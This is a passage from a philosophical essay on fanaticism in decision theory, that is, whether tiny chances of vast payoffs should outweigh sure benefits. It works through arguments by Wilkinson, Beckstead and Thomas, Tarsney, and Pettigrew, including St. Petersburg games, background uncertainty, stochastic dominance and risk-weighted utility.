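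Wilkinson gives the example of a donor with $2,000. She can buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. Funding the research has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson's intuition is that she should buy the bednets, but he concludes that she should fund the research. He distrusts intuitions about small probabilities because people handle them badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when it had a 1 in a million chance. His warning is fair, but it also applies to the intuitions his own arguments depend on.

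### From a certainty to one in a billion

The simplest argument for fanaticism needs only the principle that a large enough rise in the payoff always makes up for a 1% relative cut in the chance of success. This seems hard to deny. If an operation has a 50% chance of saving a thousand people, a 1% relative cut lowers that chance to 49.5%, and surely a 49.5% chance of saving some larger number would be better.

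We can start with one life saved for certain and apply the principle repeatedly. Each step multiplies the chance of success by 0.99, so after 2,062 steps it is slightly below one in a billion. If every step is an improvement, the long shot at the end must be better than the certainty at the start. More steps would make the chance as small as we like.

How large the payoff becomes depends on how much of a rise each step requires. The table assumes 2%.

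| Steps | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **0** | Certain | 1 |
| **69** | 1 in 2 | 4 |
| **459** | 1 in 100 | 8,900 |
| **1,375** | 1 in a million | 670 billion |
| **2,062** | 1 in a billion | 5 × 10¹⁷ |

Someone who maximises expected value needs the payoff to rise by only slightly more than 1% at each step, so her final payoff would be about a billion lives. Someone who required ten times the payoff at each step would end with a number of lives 2,063 digits long. The principle also allows the required rise to grow from one step to the next, as long as it is always finite.

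### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) tell a story with the same structure in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives her 10 years with a probability of 99.9%. She accepts, and he offers more trades, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. An hour later she has made 50,000 trades. Her ticket is now good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

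Every trade looked good, yet she should surely not have made all of them. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have one of three unwelcome features:

- **Recklessness.** This is their name for fanaticism. The dying person should take some ticket that will almost certainly fail over the one that is sure to work.
- **Timidity.** At some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight decrease in its probability, however strictly we define "slight".
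- **Non-transitivity.** One prospect can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, although the first is not better than the third.

The proof starts with a theory that isn't timid. The devil can then find a series of tickets, each slightly less likely to pay out than the one before but better according to the theory. If the theory is also transitive, it ranks the last ticket above the first, which makes it reckless.

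Bounded utility and tail discounting are both timid, and Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to show how strange timidity can be. A timid theory might imply that a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people, however large, is no better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. We can split the 10% chance into a 9.9% part and a 0.1% part, then consider a series of trades. Each trade multiplies the lives saved in the 9.9% part by ten and saves one person fewer in the 0.1% part. Each looks excellent, but after 1,000 trades there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and the 0.1% part saves nobody. Anyone who follows the timid theory must therefore reject at least one trade, giving up ten times as many lives in the 9.9% part to save one more person in the 0.1% part.

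Someone who believes utility has a ceiling can explain why she refuses long shots, but she has to believe the ceiling applies to lives as well as money.

Wilkinson adds a problem about scale. Suppose that no number of lives saved at a one in a billion chance is better than saving 1,000 people for certain, but that some number is better than saving one person for certain. Multiplying both payoffs in the second choice by 1,000 then reverses the answer, although the probabilities and the ratio of the payoffs are unchanged. Suppose instead that a one in a billion chance is never better than any sure good, even curing one headache. Then somewhere between certainty and one in a billion there must be two almost identical probabilities such that no payoff at the lower one is better than curing a headache at the higher one. Defenders of bounded utility will accept that scale matters, which seems much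 easier to live with than the second problem.

### Depending on ancient Egypt

Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face a version of a standard objection to maximising average welfare. If we should maximise average welfare, then whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because their lives count towards the average. This seems absurd, since nothing the couple does can affect the Egyptians.

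We can illustrate this with the formula used earlier for bounded utility, *V* ÷ (*V* + 10 billion), where *V* now covers everything of value in the past as well as the future. Suppose someone can save 500 people for certain or take a 1 in 100 million chance of saving a trillion. If the rest of history contains nothing of value, saving the 500 raises expected utility five times as much as the long shot. But if 100 billion people have already lived good lives, the long shot is about twice as good as saving the 500. The ancient Egyptians are a small part of that total, but in a close case the value of their lives could change which option is better, so a donor might have to study ancient Egypt before choosing a charity.

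Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about space. On a timid theory, creating a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability is not always better, because of what might exist in a galaxy that nobody can reach.

Someone could adopt a rule under which adding a known amount of value to every outcome never changes her choice. Wilkinson argues that *uncertainty* about how much value the past contained can still change it. With certain kinds of uncertainty, the risky option *stochastically dominates* the safe one, meaning that the world is at least as likely to reach any given level of value if she takes the risk, and more likely to reach some levels. Nearly all decision theorists agree that she should then take the risk. But she also knows that she would prefer the safe option if she learned exactly how much value the past contained, whatever the amount. Wilkinson imagines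 her spending years excavating the ancient cities of the Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know less than they do about Egypt, and then switching to the safe option, as she knew from the start she would.

Tarsney gives an example in which it seems reasonable to care about people nobody can affect. A black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity has time to build one spacecraft. There are two possible designs, and each works only if a different one of two equally likely theories in physics is true. If the first theory is true, the universe is so large that it almost certainly contains many other civilisations. If the second is true, humans are probably alone. Tarsney would build the spacecraft that works if the second theory is true, because intelligent life will then probably survive somewhere whichever theory is right.

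I find it hard to call that choice absurd, so not every dependence on distant events is a defect. But such dependence is much easier to accept in Tarsney's example than in the choice between two charities.

### Giving everyone the same chances

The argument for Charity B over Charity A was that everyone in danger would prefer it. An extra step extends this argument to options that help different people. Suppose the safe bet saves 500 people, and a million groups of 501 people are also in danger. One option is to pick a group at random and save it, which is better than the safe bet because it is certain to save 501 people. Another option has a one in a million chance of saving all the groups, 501 million people in total, and otherwise saves nobody.

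Each person in the groups has a one in a million chance of survival under either option. If two options are equally good whenever they give everyone the same chances, then the one in a million chance of saving 501 million people is also better than saving 500 for certain. The same reasoning works with any number of groups, so it leads to fanaticism.

Tarsney considers an argument of this kind the most compelling one for fanaticism, but it doesn't persuade him. Picking one group is sure to save 501 people, while the long shot will almost certainly save no one. Someone who cares how the world as a whole turns out can treat this difference as important, even though it doesn't affect any one person's chances.

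### A game worth more than any of its prizes

The main argument against fanaticism starts from the St. Petersburg game, which led Nicolaus Bernoulli to suggest ignoring small probabilities. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the expected value is infinite, although every prize is finite.

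When the prizes are money, there is an easy reply, because an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. The reply fails if the prizes are lives saved and each life counts equally. The problem also affects some people who don't maximise expected value. For any prize, a fanatic must agree that a small chance of some greater prize is better than getting the first for certain. We can therefore build a game that she prefers to every prize it contains, by choosing prizes that grow fast enough.

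Tarsney uses such games to construct a sequence of trades that goes badly for a fanatic. The table gives a version for someone who maximises expected lives saved. The Blue and Double Blue games depend on the same blue coin, and the Green game depends on a separate green coin.

| First tails | Green | Blue | Double Blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Toss 1** | 2 lives | 4 lives | 8 lives |
| **Toss 2** | 4 lives | 8 lives | 16 lives |
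| **Toss 3** | 8 lives | 16 lives | 32 lives |
| **Toss *n*** | 2ⁿ lives | 2 × 2ⁿ lives | 4 × 2ⁿ lives |

She first chooses between Blue and Double Blue. If she chooses Double Blue, she sees the result of the blue coin and can then exchange her prize for a turn at Green. Suppose she has won 1,024 lives. Green has only a 1 in 512 chance of saving that many, but its expected value is infinite, so she makes the exchange. She would do the same with any other prize.

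If she can foresee this, she knows that if she chooses Double Blue, she will end up playing Green. Blue is better than Green, so she chooses Blue. But if she had chosen Double Blue and kept her prize, she would have saved twice as many people, however the blue coin landed.

A fanatic could resolve in advance to keep the prize. Tarsney doubts that this helps, because it isn't clear why her earlier plan should override what she now has good reason to prefer. He thinks her best reply is that even a perfectly rational person will sometimes do worse than she could have when a gamble has infinitely many possible results. That reply is respectable, but doing worse in this way is still a drawback of being a fanatic.

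Games like these also raise a problem for the arguments *in favour* of fanaticism. Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument assumes that if you know what you would prefer after learning more, you should prefer it now. Suppose a fanatic is choosing between two St. Petersburg games with the same prizes, one played with a blue coin and one with a green coin. Whatever the blue game turns out to pay, she would rather have the green game, so she should prefer the green game now. By the same reasoning she should also prefer the blue game to the green one, but she can't prefer each to the other.

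The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell raised this kind of objection in 2023 against both the Indus Valley argument and Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies. Zachary Goodsell found a similar conflict in the idea that options are equally good if they give everyone the same chances. With infinitely many possible results, every result of one option can be better than every result of another, even though each person has the same chances under both. Kacper Kowalczyk, who defends a view close to fanaticism, has shown that related arguments have the same difficulty.

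A fanatic can limit these principles to gambles with finitely many results, and the arguments then work. Philosophers disagree about whether that limit is reasonable or just convenient. Goodsell has also shown that a consistent decision theory can allow unlimited utilities and keep most of the usual principles, so the games don't prove that fanaticism is incoherent.

### A million trades that end in a loss

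Someone put off by all this might decide always to refuse long shots. She would take a large enough sure benefit over a small enough change in the probability of a good outcome, whatever was at stake and however likely that outcome already was. Tarsney proves that this policy leads to circular preferences.

To put numbers on his proof, suppose she always prefers saving 500 people for certain to a one in a million chance of saving any number. A wheel has a million equally likely slots, and at first 500,000,500 people will be saved wherever it stops. Before anyone spins it, she is offered the chance to save 500 more people wherever it stops, in exchange for saving 500,000,500 fewer if it stops on slot 1. She accepts, because the loss has only a one in a million chance of mattering. She then gets the same offer for each of the other slots in turn.

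| Trades accepted | Lives saved in slots that have had their loss | Lives saved in the other slots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **0** | None yet | 500,000,500 |
| **1** | 500 | 500,001,000 |
| **500,000** | 250,000,000 | 750,000,500 |
| **1,000,000** | 500,000,000 | None left |

By the end, every slot has gained 500 lives a million times and lost 500,000,500 once. She started with 500,000,500 people certain to be saved and now has 500,000,000. Each of the million trades seemed to her an improvement, but together they guarantee that 500 fewer people are saved.

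A person who maximises expected value would have refused the first trade, because it loses 0.0005 of a life on average. Bounded utility and tail discounting also avoid the circle, but only because they sometimes favour a tiny change in probability over a sure benefit. Quantile discounting never does this below its threshold, and it leads into the circle.

Tarsney's proof rests on three assumptions, which are weaker than those behind any of the arguments for fanaticism. They are that any outcome could be at least slightly better, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that rational preferences are never circular. The last is the easiest to give up, and Tarsney notes that a very long circle does less damage than a short one. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, it would take at least 10¹⁵ trades to trap the diplomat, and nobody is likely to offer her even a million.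 Tarsney still regards circular preferences as a serious drawback.

### A range of permissible attitudes

By 2026 Tarsney had concluded that rationality rules out both extremes but permits a range of attitudes between them. A person may maximise a bounded utility and set its upper limit wherever she likes. She may also have *incomplete* preferences, which means that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good.

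Incomplete preferences let her refuse long shots for a long time without forming cyclic preferences. Suppose she comes to the wheel with no settled view about the trades, except that 500,000,500 lives for certain are better than 500,000,000. Each time she accepts a trade, she treats the new position as at least as good as the old one. She can accept 999,999 trades this way but must refuse the last, because it would leave her with something she already considers worse than her starting point. Tarsney grants that someone who went this far might be unreasonably averse to long shots, but he doesn't think she would be irrational.

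Other recent work looks for ways to avoid fanaticism. Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson point out that its opponents can deny that a large enough payoff always makes up for a slight cut in probability. Frank Hong has applied knowledge-based discounting to the St. Petersburg game. Under this rule, people take for granted whatever they know. If a player knows that the coin won't land heads a thousand times in a row, she can leave out the prizes that require such a run, and the game has a finite value.

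The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes the more sweeping reply that formal decision theory fails at such magnitudes. This has some merit, since principles such as transitivity seem obvious because they work well in ordinary choices, and a choice about a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life is nothing like those. But the reply leaves unclear where the theory stops working, and the wheel led to circular preferences without any payoff above a billion lives.

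### What follows for a one in a million chance

Fanaticism is a claim about every probability, however small, so rejecting it is not a reason to dismiss a one in a million chance. Someone could maximise expected value for payoffs up to 10²⁴ lives and have a utility that levels off beyond that. She would not be a fanatic, and Tarsney's coin trades would not trap her, but she would still choose a one in a million chance of saving 8 billion people over saving 500 for certain.

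Accepting fanaticism doesn't settle the choice either, because it guarantees only that *some* payoff is large enough. The stepwise argument lets us work out how large a rise in the payoff a person can require at each step and still accept the long shot actually on offer. Going from certainty to one in a million takes 1,375 cuts, each 1% of the remaining probability. If she starts with 500 lives saved for certain and the long shot could save the 8 billion people alive today, she should take it if she requires a rise of no more than about 1.2% per step. If it could save Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, she can require up to about 2.3%. Someone who requires 1.5% would need about 390 billion lives at stake, so she would refuse the long shot if she counted only people alive today and accept it if she counted future generations.

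Only one of the arguments for fanaticism rules out asking for a 1.5% chance. Its premise is that options are equally good whenever they give everyone the same chances. If so, a one in a million chance of saving 501 million people is better than saving 500 for certain, so a person can't ask for a noticeably higher chance than someone who maximises expected value does.

The diplomat can't consistently hold that 500 certain lives are better than a one in a million change in probability, whatever the stakes and the baseline risk. But she can turn down the diplomatic service without committing herself to that rule. It takes 1,535 steps to reach her own chance of 2 in ten million. If she counts only people alive today, she should join only if the rise in payoff she asks for at each step is no more than about 1.09%, compared with the 1.01% that maximising expected value requires.

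## Whether the theories still disagree in practice

The diplomat doesn't know how well people and animals lived in the past, or whether other galaxies contain life, and neither career will change any of this. *Background uncertainty* is uncertainty about how much value the world contains whatever she does. Tarsney argues that it matters to her choice, even though it is the same for both careers, because it can make a long shot stochastically dominate a safe bet. Every theory that respects dominance then requires choosing the long shot, including theories that don't rank options by expected value.

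### How background uncertainty produces dominance

Suppose a safe bet saves one life, and a long shot has a probability *p* of saving *r* lives. Pick any level of total value. If the background alone reaches that level, both options reach it. If the background falls short by no more than one life, the safe bet makes up the difference. If it falls short by no more than *r* lives, the long shot makes up the difference with probability *p*. So the long shot is at least as likely to reach the level if

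*p* × (chance of falling short by up to *r*) ≥ chance of falling short by up to 1.

The long shot dominates only if this holds at every level. It doesn't if she knows the background exactly, because the safe bet is then certain to add one life and the long shot isn't. But if the background could vary by billions of lives, it will rarely fall short of a given level by as little as one life.

For a worked example, let the background follow a *Laplace distribution*, which has a central peak and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its scale, *s*, measures how wide it is, and half the probability lies within about 0.7*s* of the centre. If we measure value from the centre, the chance that the background is below a level *x* in the lower half is ½e^(*x*/*s*). The chance that it falls short of *x* by up to *r* is therefore ½e^(*x*/*s*) × (1 − e^(−*r*/*s*)). Replacing *r* with 1 gives the chance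 of falling short by up to one life. The factor ½e^(*x*/*s*) cancels, which leaves

*p*(1 − e^(−*r*/*s*)) ≥ 1 − e^(−1/*s*).

Levels above the centre are easier for the long shot, so this condition is enough. When *s* is large, the right-hand side is almost exactly 1/*s*.

If *r* is much smaller than *s*, the condition becomes *p* × *r* ≥ 1, which is the expected-value test. If *r* is much larger than *s*, it becomes *p* ≥ 1/*s*, however large the payoff is. The table uses a scale of a billion lives.

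| Lives the long shot could save | Chance needed to match the safe bet's expected value | Chance needed to dominate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **100 million** | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 95 million |
| **1 billion** | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 630 million |
| **8 billion** | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 1 billion |
| **10¹⁶** | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 1 in 1 billion |

With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a one in a million chance of saving them easily passes the test, but a one in a trillion chance fails, even though it would save 10,000 lives in expectation. When a long shot fails, dominance rules out neither taking it nor declining it.

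Much less background uncertainty is enough when the stakes are ordinary. *Exceeding Expectations* describes someone who is 95% sure that the background lies within 500 lives of its central value. She can do nothing, or take a gamble that has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people. The gamble has the higher expected value if its chance of saving them is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%. If the gamble could save 2,000 people instead of two, these thresholds are 0.025% and 0.3%, so dominance requires a chance twelve times as high as expected value does.

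### Where the threshold lies

*Exceeding Expectations* puts the threshold at probably no more than one in a billion when the safe bet saves one life. This assumes that the middle half of the background distribution spans at least a billion lives, which Tarsney considers conservative.

The threshold rises in proportion to the number of people the safe bet saves. With the table's scale of a billion lives, a long shot needs a chance of about 1 in 2 million to dominate saving 500 people. A 1 in a million chance of saving everyone alive today is therefore high enough, but the diplomat's chance of 2 in 10 million is too low. The scale would have to be about 2.6 billion lives for her career to dominate the health job.

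This proportionality avoids the problem that fixed thresholds have with shares of a large effort. A donor who gives half as much halves both the number of lives she could save for certain and her effect on the risk, so the verdict stays the same.

Tarsney estimates the background uncertainty in a 2026 book from creatures that have lived on Earth. Past humans alone leave an uncertainty of billions of lives. If the average vertebrate counts for at least a ten-thousandth as much as a human, the uncertainty is far greater, and the threshold for a safe bet that saves one life falls to around 1 in 10¹⁴.

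Tarsney applies this to a donor with $3,500, about the cost of saving one life through a good public health charity. By Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of what biosecurity spending achieves, with a cautious baseline risk, her donation would lower the risk of extinction by 1.4 in 10¹³. A more optimistic estimate by Benjamin Todd gives 3.5 in 10¹⁰. Tarsney divides both by 100, because humanity might survive this century and still not achieve most of its potential. The first result, 1.4 in 10¹⁵, is below the threshold, and the second, 3.5 in 10¹², is above it.

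He thinks it very likely that a careful analysis would find the donation to existential risk dominant, since a 1% chance that Todd is right would be enough. Thorstad objects to this kind of argument from a small probability. The result also depends heavily on how much background uncertainty comes from animals and other sources. With a spread of only a billion lives, even Todd's figure would be too low for the donation to dominate. The diplomat's case is easier because, on Tarsney's wider estimate, her chance is far above the threshold.

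### What the argument assumes

The background distribution must have **heavy enough tails**, meaning that very good and very bad backgrounds must not become improbable too quickly. A bell curve does not meet this condition, however wide it is. With a standard deviation of a billion lives, a one in a million chance of a huge payoff does not dominate a safe bet that saves one life. But dominance fails only at levels of value about 1,000 standard deviations below the centre, and the chance of a background that bad is around 10⁻²¹⁷⁰⁰⁰. Anyone who refuses the long shot for that reason gives great weight to a minute probability, which is what critics of fanaticism object to.

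Tarsney also gives two reasons to expect heavier tails. Cosmologists know of no upper limit on the size of the universe, and if someone gives even a little probability to a heavy-tailed distribution, her overall distribution will have heavy tails too. The tails might be so heavy that total value has no expected value, as in the distributions Wilkinson discusses. Dominance would still be defined, because it only requires comparing probabilities.

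The lower tail matters as well. If someone is sure that the rest of the universe can't be worse than empty, a safe bet guarantees a total of at least one life. A long shot doesn't, so it can't dominate the safe bet.

The background must be independent of the long shot's success. Suppose the diplomat could prevent a war only if the rest of the universe happened to be good. Her success would never improve a bad total, while the health job would improve every bad total by 500 lives. Her career then couldn't dominate the health job, however uncertain the background was. Real correlations are probably weaker, but some are likely, because the same facts about physics or consciousness could affect both the background and the value of humanity's future.

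The argument requires value to be additive, meaning that the total is the background value plus whatever she adds. If average welfare mattered instead, saving 500 people would make less difference in a larger population, and the calculation wouldn't apply. The argument does work if utility is bounded, because a better outcome always has a higher utility, even near the upper bound, so the dominant option still has the higher expected utility.

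Someone who ranks her options only by the difference she makes can ignore what her choice doesn't affect. For her, saving 500 people for certain is still very different from almost certainly saving nobody. If she cares instead about the total value of the world, she has to accept that her choice may depend on her ignorance of distant places and times, as it did in Wilkinson's Indus Valley example.

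### When risk aversion favours extinction

Dominance can also fail because preventing extinction makes some terrible future more likely. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines a donor choosing between the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the risk of extinction, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity. In the table, one unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy life.

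| Future | Value | Chance if she gives to neither | Effect of the Happy Future Fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Long and happy** | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | Up by 1 in 10 billion |
| **Mediocre, or happy but shorter** | 10¹¹ | About 99% | Up by 1 in 100,000 |
| **Extinction within a century** | 10⁴ | 1% | Down by 1 in 100,000 |
| **Long and miserable** | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | Up by 1 in a trillion |

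The Happy Future Fund adds about a billion happy years in expectation. But Pettigrew uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility*, which lets a risk-averse person give extra weight to bad outcomes. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. In Pettigrew's main example, the function raises the probability to the power of 1.5. A 50% chance of seeing 100 new bird species, and otherwise none, is then worth the same as seeing about 35 for certain.

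This seemingly mild risk aversion greatly changes the weight given to small chances. The long happy future has a 1 in 100,000 chance but gets a weight of about 1 in 32 million, while the long miserable one has a 1 in 10 million chance and gets a weight of 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future therefore has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely. Under the theory, the Happy Future Fund is worse than doing nothing, and the Quiet End Foundation is better than both.

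Pettigrew extends this to people who aren't risk-averse themselves. He argues that when a choice could harm other people, we should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them, as the leader of a group of roped climbers should before a dangerous section. He doesn't recommend hastening extinction, and he expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist's other assumptions.

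The verdict depends on how good the long happy future is compared with how bad the miserable one is, but not on the baseline risk of extinction. If the happy future were three times as good as the miserable one is bad, the main example would favour the Happy Future Fund. A person's attitude to an even chance of seeing some birds is also weak evidence about how she should treat a chance of 1 in 100,000.

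Pettigrew's argument applies to preventing extinction, not to preventing existential catastrophes in general. A billion years of misery would also be an existential catastrophe, and a risk-averse person has good reason to make it less likely. If the diplomat's work only moves probability from extinction to a good future, his risk function gives that change about 50% more weight than its probability.

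Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* suggests a more general reply to risk aversion. Over a long series of choices, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value every time, and Zhao thinks this should guide each choice. This reply has the same weakness as other long-run arguments, because nothing else in the series could make up for a miserable future.

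### How Pettigrew's theory fits with dominance

Buchak's theory respects stochastic dominance, so it doesn't allow anyone to reject a dominant option, however risk-averse they are. The donor in Pettigrew's example can refuse to give to the Happy Future Fund because giving raises the chance of the worst outcome by 1 in a trillion, but the example includes no background uncertainty.

We can add a Laplace background to his example. The fund raises the chance of the happy future by 100 times as much as the chance of the miserable one. If we ignore the small gain from mediocre futures, it dominates doing nothing only if

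e^(10¹⁹/*s*) ≤ 100,

so *s* must be at least 10¹⁹ ÷ ln 100, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ happy years. This is hundreds of times the spread that Tarsney's book treats as safe to assume. The true spread may be larger, but we can't rely on background uncertainty to rule out Pettigrew's conclusion.

### Disagreements that remain

If the diplomat's work doesn't make a miserable future more likely, and the background is as uncertain as Tarsney thinks, the theories mostly agree about her career. Her career then dominates the alternative, meaning it is at least as good at every percentile of total value. Even a quantile discounter therefore has to choose it, although quantile discounting seemed to let people ignore a one in a million cut in risk. People who ignore improbable *states*, or who care only about their own contribution, can still refuse it, but they must then reject the rule of choosing the option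 that dominates in total value.

Disputes about the numbers remain. Background uncertainty can never make an option with a lower expected value dominant. If the diplomat's net change in risk is 2 in ten billion and she counts only people alive today, the argument gives her no reason to leave the health job.

The theories also disagree about chances below the threshold. In Tarsney's example, anyone could now be an asymptomatic carrier of a new pathogen capable of causing human extinction. If humanity's future is valuable enough, a person who maximises expected value might have to wear full protective equipment to work and never eat in a restaurant again. Dominance doesn't require these precautions, because the chance that they would save humanity is too small compared with the burden, and someone with a bounded utility function or a permissive view like Tarsney's can skip them.
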